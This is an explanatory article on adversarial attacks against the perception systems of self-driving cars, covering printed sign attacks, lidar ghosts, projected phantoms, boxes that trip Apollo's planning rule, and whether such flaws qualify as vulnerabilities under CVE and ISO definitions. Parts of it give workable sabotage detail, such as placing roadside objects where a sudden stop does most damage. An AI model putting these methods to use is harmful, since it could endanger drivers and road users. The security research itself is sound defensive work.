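For years, few researchers checked whether their attacks changed how a car drove. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers and found that only 25.4% of the attacks and defences in them were tested at the system level. The figure was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied component, compared with 100% in research on drone attacks. Cost probably explains much of the difference between car and drone research, since a suitable self-driving car cost about $250,000.

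Shen and colleagues then tested three published methods of hiding a stop sign in a simulator, at five speeds and in various light and weather conditions. All three were very effective against the recognition model, but two never made the car run the stop sign. The third hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 metres, yet the car ran it only at 10 mph. At higher speeds, the tracker had picked up the sign from farther away and still had it stored when the car had to stop.

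*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used more realistic recognition data. The researchers filmed printed attack signs beside a real road, measured how often the models recognised them at each distance, and used those rates in a simulated car. The car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the best attack succeeded 71% of the time against its recognition model. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. In one attack, the model still recognised the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the car detected the sign before it had to brake.

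The simulation dropped detections at random within each stretch of road, which treats frames as independent. It may therefore have underestimated attacks that cause misses in many consecutive frames. The researchers also showed that attacks could succeed when designed to account for the car's braking distance and the sign's apparent size, which raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. A supplier therefore can't dismiss a flaw in a component just because the first attack on it fails to affect the whole car.

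### Traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. It was unclear how far this applied to other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four cars. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which model they left out or which result belonged to which car.

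One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers did not know how the cars' software worked, so they designed each attack against two publicly available models and tested whether it also worked on the cars. Three attacks, two models and five functions gave 30 combinations. They tested each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

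Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time. The other two succeeded every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

The researchers' main explanation is a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign, whereas ordinary tracking typically forgets an object within about three seconds. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, an attack has to work throughout the approach. To make a false sign appear, it only has to work once. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack has the same chance *x* of succeeding in each:

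chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of creating a false one. Brief phantoms may therefore be a greater threat to these cars than stickers that hide a real sign most of the time.

But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the attacks fooled had it. Attacks designed against public models may not carry over well to commercial ones. The low speed also gave the cars far more chances to recognise the sign, since a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Each combination was also tried only three times, and an attack that works a third of the time will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

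The study is good evidence that sign-hiding attacks, as published, do not work on most cars. It is also fairly strong evidence that the one affected car is vulnerable. Outsiders who knew nothing about its software used printed stickers to keep the stop sign off its display in all six attempts. The researchers measured only the display, so the study does not show whether the brakes of any of these cars would have responded differently.

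### Following an error from the sensor to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a general method for tracing these effects, based on 121 papers about cars, drones and ground robots. Their System Error Propagation Graph is a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box represents an attack, an error inside the system, or a physical result such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one box to lead to the next. The errors also have ratings, including:

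- precision: how exactly the attacker controls the error
- continuity: how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame
- intensity: how far the error exceeds ordinary faults
- distance: how close the error's effect is to the vehicle

In one example, an attacker uses false lidar pulses to create a ghost car and force the victim's car to brake hard. The lidar's recognition model must first detect a vehicle. Sensor fusion must then give that detection more weight than the camera image, which shows an empty road. The error can then reach the brakes in two ways.

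The short route goes straight to planning, which triggers hard braking only if the ghost is close. Modern lidars make it difficult to create a ghost within 5 metres, partly because a real car that close would return a dense cloud of points.

The longer route starts with a moving ghost farther away. If the attack works in fewer than 90% of frames, the ghost's continuity rating in the graph is medium at best. Medium continuity is enough for the tracker to fill the gaps and raise the rating to high, so the same component that protected the cars against hidden signs helps the attacker here. Prediction software then extends the ghost's path and may predict that it is about to cut in front of the car. The planner commands hard braking to avoid the expected collision, and the control system applies the brakes.

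Errors in localisation, the car's estimate of its own position, spread in a similar way. A false satellite signal shifts the estimate, but fusion may correct it using motion sensors and lidar. If the error remains, planning calculates a path from the wrong starting point, and the control system may steer the car off the road.

Zhang and colleagues draw eight findings from their graphs, six of which concern obstacles to an attack or weaknesses in how researchers test it:

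- Fusion makes attacks on a single sensor much harder, yet researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against it.
- Weather, lighting and limited knowledge of the target make attacks less precise.
- Some attacks only work if the error lasts for many consecutive frames.
- A false object usually has to be close to force a sudden reaction, but close objects are the hardest to fake.
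- Simplified test systems can mislead. Apollo, for example, does not predict the movement of parked cars, which undermines an attack that relies on such predictions.
- Indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a delayed detection, only cause harm in particular traffic situations.

The other two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error, as they do with the ghost car. Localisation errors can also spread to object detection, prediction and planning, because all three depend on the car's estimated position.

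The researchers also identify 12 attack routes that earlier work had overlooked. Four use false labels or lidar points to make the car misidentify objects or lose track of them. Two more carry camera or lidar errors into tracking, and one of these uses sound or electromagnetic interference to blur the image. Another delays one sensor so that fusion combines old data with new, and another uses a small localisation error to distort the predicted paths of other vehicles. Two each attack a pair of sensors together, one the camera and lidar, the other the satellite receiver and motion sensor. Of the remaining two, one places false objects where they trigger an overcautious planning rule, and the other combines several attacks in sequence.

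The researchers tested three of these routes on recorded driving data. Switching a nearby car's label between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second made the tracker discard the car's history. A one-second lidar delay made the system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. A localisation error of less than a metre made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. Because the researchers inserted the errors directly into the data, they showed that later stages can pass such errors on, but not that an attacker could produce them on a road.

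The graph has similar limits. Experts draw it by hand, and it contains no probabilities. When 15 specialists reviewed graphs of papers they knew well, at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every measure of correctness, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graph is mainly useful for planning a test, because each arrow gives the investigator a condition to check.

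Planning deserves a test of its own. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, found nine flaws in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Seven of them could make a car stop permanently. One Apollo rule leaves 0.4 metres beside each obstacle and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining gap is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. Take an invented lane 2.9 metres wide, with a cardboard box just outside each edge:

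2.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.1 metres

The car stops, although it would fit between the boxes with almost 0.8 metres to spare. It detects the boxes correctly, so this is not a perception-based attack. But falsely detected boxes in the same places would trigger the same planning rule, so a perception error that looks harmless can make the planner stop the car.

### Whether anyone would carry out such an attack

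Manufacturers can reasonably object that many demonstrations are unrealistic. Researchers often know the model they are attacking, choose the lighting and aim their equipment at a slow or stationary target. Someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler methods, such as throwing a rock.

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a University of California report, tries to measure how likely attackers are to use each type of attack. It sorts the attacks from 56 research papers into eight types and rates each type for ease of deployment, stealth and cost. It then converts the ratings to numbers between 1/3 and 1 and multiplies them. A higher score means an attacker is more likely to choose that type.

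| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of an object | High | High | Low | 1 |
| Printed patch | High | Medium | Low | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering an object | Medium | Medium | Low | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | High | High | High | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Low | Low | Medium | 0.07 |
| Projected light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
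| Laser or infrared light | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |
| Sound | Low | Low | High | 0.04 |

The ranking supports the objection for some attacks. For example, one laser set-up cost about $10,000, was hard to carry, and was easy to see. The objection is much weaker for printed images, which anyone can make and disguise as roadside advertising.

The exact scores are less reliable. Chakraborty and Chen assigned the ratings subjectively and used only three of the seven factors they identified. They rated projection as expensive, although the phantom researchers' projector cost about $300. With a low cost rating, projection would score 0.11 and overtake electromagnetic interference. They also left out effectiveness. Printed patches rank second, yet they failed in 28 of the 30 combinations on commercial cars. The scores estimate which methods would appeal to an attacker, not how severe a vulnerability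 is.

The best-documented attacks outside the laboratory are on satellite navigation near conflict zones. For cameras and lidar, the evidence comes mostly from researchers' demonstrations. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo driverless car that got stuck at traffic cones for more than 10 minutes, even though its display showed the surroundings correctly. A remote operator intervened twice and made things worse. Nobody had attacked the car, but the incident shows that ordinary objects can immobilise a commercial vehicle and that human help may not solve the problem quickly.

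An attacker may also have reasons to prefer this method to throwing a rock. Wan and colleagues suggest that a competitor might want to damage a company's reputation, or that someone might block traffic for political or financial gain. A box by the roadside looks harmless, and the attacker can put it where a sudden stop does the most damage, such as at a motorway exit or outside a fire station.

### What a report should show

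A convincing report connects the false measurement to something the machine does. It should contain:

- the exact model, hardware and software version, and which sensors and driver-assistance functions were active
- what the attacker needed to know, own and reach, including the cost and visibility of the equipment
- a recording of each available stage, from the sensor data to the brakes or steering, with times and distances
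- identical runs without the attack, and with a harmless change of the same kind, such as a plain sticker or steady light
- the number of attempts, including failures, at speeds and distances at which the machine normally operates
- what the driver or remote operator could see and do, and how much time they had

Some of this evidence may be impossible to collect because the product does not expose it or because a test at normal speed would endanger people. A researcher can then combine a slow test on a real car with a faster one in simulation, as long as they state which result came from which test. Shen and colleagues checked their simulator against 20 real drives past an attacked sign and found an average correlation of 0.75 between the simulated and real recognition results. This supports the simulated recognition, but not necessarily the simulated braking. The researcher should list in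 the report any stage they could not test, because the supplier may be able to test it.

A driver's ability to intervene depends on how the attack affects the car. An attentive driver has several seconds to notice that the car is not slowing for a stop sign. Sudden braking leaves almost no time to react, and the driver behind cannot control it. A driverless taxi may have nobody to take over.

By this standard, the doctored advertisement that stopped a Tesla and the stereo-camera attack that triggered emergency braking are stronger evidence than the flashing light aimed at OpenPilot or the sign projected for the Mobileye. Only the first two attacks were shown to activate the brakes.

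## Testing the attack against the definitions of a vulnerability

Showing that an attack affects the brakes does not establish that the flaw behind it is a vulnerability. Official definitions differ, so a researcher and a supplier can each rely on the wording that suits them.

Five definitions of a vulnerability matter most for machines with sensors. One is CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page in the disclosure guide of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and suppliers handle vulnerability reports. The CVE Program includes its definition in the rules for numbering authorities. Vehicle engineers have ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), usually cited as ISO/SAE 21434. Internet engineers have Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), which they know as RFC 4949. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has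 a legal definition for products with digital elements, but leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval rules.

| Definition | What counts as the fault | What an attacker must be able to do | Main room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Any "set of conditions or behaviors" | Violate an explicit or implicit security policy | What the implicit policy is |
| CVE Program | One or more weaknesses in a product, or any set of conditions or behaviours | Harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or violate a policy | Whether both halves must apply |
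| ISO/SAE | A defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour | Use it as part of a deliberate attack | Whether a false perception compromises a "cybersecurity property" |
| Shirey | A flaw or weakness in design, implementation, or operation and management | Violate the system's security policy | Whether an unwritten policy counts |
| European Union | A "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of the product | Exploit it by means of a "cyber threat" | Whether light or sound is a cyber threat |

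### Design flaws and unwritten policies

None of the five definitions requires a coding error. Shirey lists vulnerabilities in design or specification separately from those in implementation. ISO/SAE's examples of a weakness include a design flaw and a missing requirement. An accelerometer filter with the wrong cutoff fits the first, and a recognition model with no requirement to reject projected images fits the second. CERT/CC's longer list of causes includes design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment.

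An older CVE definition, which the current rules no longer contain, was narrower. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, quotes it as a "weakness in the computational logic (e.g., code)" of software and hardware. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* uses the same wording. A supplier could argue that an overloaded amplifier falls outside this definition because it has no computational logic. The argument is weaker for a recognition model, whose weights determine what it computes. Even this definition allowed for remedies other than new code, such as changing a specification.

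The current CVE definition uses a semicolon to join a statement about harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability with CERT/CC's wording about violating a policy. If both must apply, a researcher has to show which of the three properties the attack harmed. A phantom pedestrian makes the car's record of its surroundings false, which is a loss of integrity. A car that stops in the road for no reason is also briefly unavailable. The researcher can probably meet both conditions, but may not need to. Rule 4.1.2 lists reduced availability and "another violation of security policy" as separate examples of a security impact, which suggests that either is enough.

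ISO/SAE's definition depends on a chain of other definitions rather than on a security policy. An attack path is a set of deliberate actions that compromise a cybersecurity property and lead to harm for a road user. In the billboard test, the weakness was that the Tesla accepted a stop sign inside an advertisement. The deliberate actions were inserting the sign and playing the advertisement, and the harm would be a sudden stop with another car close behind. A car maker would have difficulty denying that the attack compromised a cybersecurity property, because the standard defines such a property as any attribute that can be worth protecting. However, the standard is voluntary and applies only to systems whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021, so it did not apply to the cars in the phantom experiments.

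The definitions also differ on whether a weakness must be deliberately exploitable to count as a vulnerability. Several of those that NIST collects refer to a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger, so an ordinary advertisement that happened to contain a stop sign could be enough to reveal a vulnerability. Under ISO/SAE's definition, the advertisement would reveal a weakness, which would be a vulnerability only if somebody could also exploit it deliberately.

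The Cyber Resilience Act uses the definition of "cyber threat" in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which covers any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people. The definition does not limit the action to sending data over a network, so a beam of light could qualify. The Cyber Resilience Act also defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". A flaw that researchers have demonstrated only in a simulator or on a parked car could be a vulnerability without being exploitable in this sense.

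### The CVE rules as a decision procedure

The definitions leave much open, so numbering authorities also have rules for applying them. Version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, distinguishes between what an authority must do, what it should do and what it may do. Taken in numerical order, the rules that matter for perception-based attacks amount to nine questions:

1. Has the supplier accepted that its product has a vulnerability? If so, other authorities should agree (4.1.1).
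2. Does the behaviour have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making the product less available? If not, it should not count (4.1.2).
3. Did the attack work only because an authorised user had changed a setting? If the change was well documented or commonly understood, the result should not count (4.1.3.5).
4. Is it a physical attack? If so, it should count only if a security feature, supported claim or policy defends the product against it (4.1.4).
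5. Does it rely on brute force, such as jamming a radio band? If so, it should not count, but a failure to implement common defences may (4.1.5).
6. Does it only bypass a detection or protection technique that is inherently imperfect? If so, it should normally not count (4.1.6).
7. Has the product become open to attack because technology or attitudes have changed? An authority may treat the result as a new vulnerability (4.1.13).
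8. Is the type of technology, such as machine learning, the only reason for refusing an identifier? An authority must not refuse on that basis alone (4.2.3).
9. Is the answer still unclear after a reasonable effort in good faith? Then the authority should assign an identifier (4.4.3).

Only the eighth question rests on a mandatory rule; the others rest on recommendations and permissions, which leaves an authority considerable freedom. Under the rule about suppliers, other authorities should accept a supplier's admission, but there is no such rule for a denial.

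Question 3 might count against the one phantom demonstration for which the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature in the Tesla, although an experimental feature is unlikely to be well documented. According to the researchers, the change did not affect the braking for the projected pedestrian, so Question 3 would not affect that test.

Question 9 addresses a disagreement that arose in a similar exercise under older rules. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered a note that their own organisation, CERT/CC, had published about gradient descent. This standard training method adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned in the note that attackers can make classifiers trained this way misclassify their inputs. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules favoured giving the problem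 a CVE identifier, but several of them and their fellow analysts thought it was better suited to the catalogue of weaknesses.

The analysts had three main concerns about assigning an identifier. Nobody owns gradient descent, some trained models never receive input from an attacker, and many organisations must promptly fix anything that has an identifier, although no complete fix exists. The concern about ownership does not apply to a particular car, and CERT/CC uses the make and model of a car to explain what it means by a product. A successful test from the roadside shows that attackers can supply input to the model. The lack of a complete fix remains a practical difficulty, but under the current rules it is no reason to withhold an identifier.

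### Light and sound as physical attacks

Rule 4.1.4 could exclude almost every perception-based attack if "physical" meant anything that works through light, sound or radio waves. The rules capitalise terms defined in the CVE glossary but leave "physical attacks" in lower case, so an authority has to infer the meaning from the examples. These include theft, damage, destruction, and access to a processor, memory or other hardware component. All of them involve someone who can reach the product itself.

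The exclusion probably exists because few products can withstand an attacker who is free to take them apart. That reason does not apply to someone at the roadside with a projector. The rules also cover radio jamming separately, which would be unnecessary if every attack through a physical medium were a physical attack. Bluetooth also uses radio, and Spring and colleagues give an example of a Bluetooth vulnerability with a CVE identifier.

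The broader reading is reasonable for accelerometers but weak for cameras and lidar. A Bluetooth receiver is built to accept data from other devices, so an attacker who sends it malicious data is using an intended input. An accelerometer is not built to receive sound, so an attacker who uses sound against it is exploiting the way its parts move, which is closer to tampering than to sending a message. Cameras and lidar, however, are built to receive light from their surroundings. Researchers also describe stickers on road signs as "physical" attacks, but they mean that the attack happens in the real world instead of in a digital image file.

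Physical contact with the product is probably the best test of whether the exclusion applies. Someone who places an extra lens over a car's camera comes close to tampering with the car, unlike someone who uses a projector, laser or loudspeaker, so an authority could reasonably apply the exclusion to the lens attack. In one of Trippel and colleagues' accelerometer experiments, the phone's own speaker played the sound from a music file, so the attacker would not need to be nearby.

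If an authority prefers the broader reading, the outcome depends on what the supplier claims. If a lidar maker advertises the fingerprint in its laser pulses as protection against spoofing, an attack that defeats the fingerprint would fall under the exception for a security feature or supported claim. If the maker added the fingerprint only to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, the exception might not apply, so the broader reading would favour suppliers that promise less.

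### How the rule on imperfect detection changed

Question 6 rests on a rule that the programme rewrote in August 2026. The earlier version, rule 4.1.7 in version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's rules, took effect in May 2025 and recommended that authorities not count attacks that bypass detection as vulnerabilities. It gave as an example of an exception a product that fails to recognise a particular pattern after its supplier expressly promised that it would. The new rule, 4.1.6, refers to "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" and makes exceptions for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and for a specific vulnerability in a supplier's implementation. The revision history describes the change as a clarification.

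Both versions were probably written with security tools in mind. No virus scanner catches every virus, so a new virus that escapes detection does not in itself reveal a vulnerability in the scanner. The new wording supports this interpretation because it places detection next to exploit mitigation, measures that make other flaws harder to exploit. If the rule covers only the detection of attacks, it does not apply to a car's detection of pedestrians.

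A supplier could still take the words literally. Object recognition is a form of detection, and every recognition model makes mistakes. On this reading, the rule could cover a sticker that hides a stop sign, because the sign bypasses the detector. It would not easily cover a phantom, because nothing goes undetected in that attack and the car instead detects something that isn't there.

The new wording changes what a researcher has to argue about hidden signs. Under the old rule, the researcher could point to a brochure that promised stop-sign recognition, but the exceptions named in the new rule are technical. It is hard to call a model fundamentally ineffective when it recognises nearly all ordinary signs, although a researcher could reply that it is ineffective against anyone who knows the trick. The researcher would have a better argument if they found a specific missing check, such as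 one for equally good matches in a stereo camera. The brochure may still help, because the new rule's exceptions are only examples and rule 4.4 includes violated claims among the matters an authority judges.

Rule 4.1.6 may become more important as car makers add defences. Suppose a maker installs software that rejects most phantoms, and a researcher finds a projection that it accepts. Under 4.1.6, the defence's failure would not normally count as a separate vulnerability. But the original flaw would still exist, and rule 4.2.8 allows an authority to treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability.

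### Three cases

#### A projected pedestrian

If an authority received a report today about the phantom that slowed a Tesla from 18 to 14 miles per hour, it could answer several of the questions easily. The researchers did not touch the car, overwhelm its camera or hide anything from it. The authority could not refuse the report simply because the car uses a trained model.

It is difficult to decide whether the attack had a security impact. The car slowed by only four miles per hour, which the supplier could describe as sensible caution. But rule 4.1.2 sets no minimum impact, and the size of the effect matters more for a severity score than for classification. The researchers' stronger argument is that a stranger decided when the car would brake. Whether this violated a security policy depends on what policy the authority believes the car implicitly has. If the authority could not decide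 after a serious effort, rule 4.4.3 would favour assigning an identifier. The doctored advertisement would make the decision easier, because it brought the car to a complete stop.

#### Sound against an accelerometer

The result for an accelerometer depends partly on which product the authority examines. Trippel and colleagues made a Fitbit count steps nobody had taken, which seems to have little security impact unless something important depends on the step count. They also used sound to take over an app that steers a toy car, which gave them access to a function that belonged to the user.

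A chip loses integrity if an outsider can dictate its measurements, even if a false reading causes no physical harm until another company's product acts on it. The companies that build the chip into their products also need to know about the problem to assess their own risks. Rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosing a vulnerability and giving it an identifier when parties other than the supplier need to assess their risks.

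Rule 4.1.5 is a poor fit for this attack. Although loud sound can resemble jamming, particularly when it overloads the amplifier, a jammed sensor gives no useful reading, and the researchers controlled the reading precisely enough to trace out a word. The main obstacle to classifying the flaw as a vulnerability is the rule on physical attacks. If the authority does not treat sound from a loudspeaker as a physical attack, the affected chips have a vulnerability. This conclusion is stronger because other chips resisted the sound, which shows that the flaw came from particular designs.

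#### Radio jamming

By contrast, the loss of signal from jamming a satellite receiver should not by itself count as a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.5 explicitly mentions jamming. An attacker with enough power can jam any radio receiver, and the supplier cannot prevent this through design.

How a machine responds to an attack may affect whether it is considered vulnerable. For example, if two drones lose their satellite signals, one might use its other sensors to hover and land, while the other keeps flying on its last known course and hits a building. If most comparable drones have a way to land safely, the maker of the second drone has left out a common defence. An authority may treat that omission as a vulnerability, but it has to decide for itself how common a defence must be for its absence to count.

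Spoofing the receiver is different because a forged signal misleads it without overpowering it. Some attacks on lidar fall between jamming and spoofing. *ATLAS*, for example, describes a flood of pulses that makes only one object disappear. The high pulse rate resembles jamming, but the effect is closer to spoofing because the attacker chooses what will be missing and the car continues to act on a scene that looks normal. A completely blinded lidar can at least report a fault. The case for classifying the selective attack as a vulnerability is therefore stronger than the case for a flood that blinds the whole sensor.

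### "The product works as designed"

Mobileye's executives argued that their system had found an image of a street sign and that this was good enough. The definitions weaken this argument because they cover design faults, and the CVE list already includes a well-known example of one, in the MD5 algorithm.

MD5 calculates a short fingerprint of a file. The fingerprint should change if the file changes, so software used MD5 to check that files and certificates were genuine. Attackers later became able to create a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. They could get a harmless file approved and then replace it with a malicious one. A program could therefore calculate MD5 exactly as specified and still be vulnerable. The weakness has the identifier CVE-2004-2761, and rule 4.1.13 cites it as an example of an algorithm becoming insecure as computing power increased.

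MD5 had a security function, so its users clearly expected that an attacker would not be able to produce collisions, whereas a driver-assistance camera is meant to recognise objects. Spring and colleagues mention another precedent, CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID. The attack used a three-dimensional model made to look like the phone's owner, and Apple responded by improving its machine-learning models. This is close to a perception-based attack on a car, and it shows that a trained model can have a vulnerability with a CVE identifier. But Face ID, like MD5, has a security function, which is to keep strangers out of a phone, so neither precedent shows that a product without a security function has an implicit security policy.

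Rule 4.1.13 cites a vulnerability that authorities recognised after attitudes changed towards plain-text protocols. Engineers once considered it acceptable to use these protocols, which send data without encryption. The designers of civilian satellite signals and early lidars similarly assumed that nobody would send false signals. That may have been reasonable at the time, but the rule allows an authority to judge the assumption by present conditions.

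Allen Householder, one of Spring's co-authors, made the more general point in 2015 that something can become vulnerable because the world around it changes. Buildings, for example, had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before people invented aircraft. Spring and colleagues apply this to stickers on stop signs, which became relevant to machine learning only when engineers began to build self-driving cars. It also applies to phantoms, since a stop sign in an advertisement could not stop a car until cars began to brake in response to camera images.

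Almost everything is vulnerable to something, and nobody expects an ordinary house to withstand an aircraft. The term "vulnerability" is still useful because Shirey's glossary separates the existence of a vulnerability from the need to fix it. Most systems have vulnerabilities, and one may be tolerable if the attack is very difficult or brings the attacker little benefit. A supplier who shows that an attack is impractical has given a reason to accept the risk, but has not shown that the vulnerability does not exist.

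The best remaining version of the argument relies on documented limits. Tesla described Autopilot as a system for fully attentive drivers, and such a warning affects what a buyer can expect. If the manual states that the car may miss some stop signs, the buyer has little reason to expect it to recognise them all. A general instruction to pay attention helps the supplier less, because it covers the driver's duties but not whether a stranger should be able to operate the brakes.

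### "A human would be fooled too"

None of the five definitions refers to what a human would have noticed. Comparing a machine with a human can still help establish what people reasonably expect from the machine. Suppose a prankster bolts a genuine metal stop sign to a post where no sign belongs. Human drivers would stop, and a car should too, because there is no good reason to ignore the sign. It would be odd to call the car's stopping a vulnerability.

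The argument is much weaker for the phantom experiments. Few drivers would stop in the middle of a road because a stop sign had appeared in a burger advertisement. The sign was on the screen for only half a second, and drivers who noticed it would probably recognise it as part of the advertisement.

Mobileye's proposed definition of "spoofing" used the human comparison differently, excluding inputs that a human would be expected to recognise as an attack. A supplier that combined the two arguments could dismiss an attack whether or not it would fool a human, but some attacks would still remain. Small stickers on a stop sign may fool a recognition model while a human sees only a dirty sign. People cannot see the infrared pulses that many lidars use, receive satellite signals, or hear the highest tones that Trippel and colleagues played. The human comparison therefore cannot exclude perception-based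 attacks as a class, and it is most useful for deciding whether the machine's response was reasonable.

### "Nobody crossed a boundary"

In a conventional attack, an outsider gains unauthorized access to a computer or data. The phantom researchers did not break into the Tesla, and anyone may show a picture beside a road. A supplier could therefore conclude that they had not crossed a security boundary.

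Many ordinary software vulnerabilities also begin with an input that anyone may send. For example, a website may let every visitor type into a search box. If a visitor can type something that makes the database reveal other customers' records, the site has a vulnerability because the input gives the visitor a power that the site's owner did not intend to grant. CERT/CC's informal description of a vulnerability similarly refers to actions that would not otherwise be available to the attacker.

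A better objection is that strangers can already stop a car by stepping into the road, and the car is supposed to brake for them. An implicit policy that no outsider may cause braking would therefore be wrong. The policy has to be that the car should brake for real hazards and valid signs, and that outsiders should not be able to cause braking by imitating them. Projecting a pedestrian or doctoring an advertisement violates this policy, but stepping into the road does not.

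The more precise policy is also harder to apply. A cardboard box in the road is a real object but may not be a hazard, and a cardboard cut-out of a child is a real object that imitates a hazard. Braking for the cut-out may be the best decision given the information the car has. People could reasonably disagree about whether this behavior is a vulnerability, so it helps if a supplier writes its policy down before anyone reports an attack.

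### Safety claims and acceptable errors

Researchers sometimes have no written security policy to rely on, but they can usually find a safety claim. Suppose a maker advertises that its car brakes automatically for pedestrians. An attack that makes a pedestrian invisible to the car contradicts that claim. An attack that makes the car detect a false pedestrian contradicts a safety claim only if the maker has also said that the car will not brake without cause.

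It is less clear that a safety claim is also a security policy. The maker may have tested the brakes against ordinary traffic and not meant to promise anything about attackers. But a buyer who relies on the claim probably does not distinguish between a pedestrian hidden by poor light and one hidden by a malicious pattern. The CVE rules require the authority to use its judgement about violated claims. The Cyber Resilience Act also gives sales material some weight, because a product's intended purpose depends partly on the manufacturer's promotional statements. These provisions make a safety claim useful evidence of an implicit security policy, but they do not settle whether it is one.

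Spring and colleagues suggest a more exact policy for trained models, based on acceptable error rates. If a supplier accepts a certain rate of false detections, an attacker who pushes the rate higher has violated the policy. They warn that security analysts may find such policies hard to reason about.

An invented example shows one difficulty. A fleet of cars drives 10 million kilometres a month, and its maker accepts one false braking per 100,000 kilometres:

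10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 acceptable false brakings a month

Suppose ordinary driving causes 60 false braking events across the fleet. An attacker then sets up a doctored billboard, and all 20 cars that pass it brake. The total is 80, which is still below the limit. An average over the whole fleet can therefore hide an attack that works every time. A useful policy would also limit how often the car may fail when someone is trying to mislead it.

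Such a limit would be hard to meet. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, which would give every product containing one a permanent entry on the CVE list. A supplier could fairly object that customers learn nothing from a label that applies to everything. Spring and colleagues thought that so many entries might still be useful as a warning to take care with these models.

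A narrower approach is to classify specific attacks on specific products. Spring and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern prevented two widely used recognition models from detecting the person wearing it. A general warning about gradient descent would be of little practical use to the owner of a security camera, but an entry about the T-shirt could recommend an infrared camera, because a pattern that works against infrared is much harder to make than a printed one.

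## Telling an attack apart from a safety shortcoming

A supplier can agree that a doctored advertisement stops its car, and that this is dangerous, but still object to calling it a vulnerability. The supplier can argue that the car has a performance limitation, meaning that it was built as specified but cannot perceive well enough to be safe in some conditions. A stop sign in an advertisement would mislead the car whether an attacker or an advertising agency had put it there. The car industry already has a branch of engineering for such problems, so labeling this one a security problem seems to add nothing.

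This objection is harder to answer than "the product works as designed", because the supplier accepts that there is a problem and says who should deal with it. It also fits how the industry's safety standards divide the causes of accidents.

### What the safety standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three documents relevant to this distinction. The oldest, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262), covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error. It is based on the assumption that a car is safe if everything works as intended, so it is little help when a working camera and a correctly running model classify a stop sign shown on a television as a real one.

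ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from two kinds of insufficiency. Engineers call this subject SOTIF. The first kind is a gap in the specification, such as no instructions for handling an uncommon road sign. The second is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. ISO lists causes that include failure to perceive the environment correctly and lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and it adds that these matter particularly for machine learning. Most of the flaws that researchers have found in cars' sensing chains would fit this description.

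ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies the same thinking to trained models. It covers wrong outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a car's AI components, and has a long chapter on training data. An engineer following it might ask whether the training images should have included projections.

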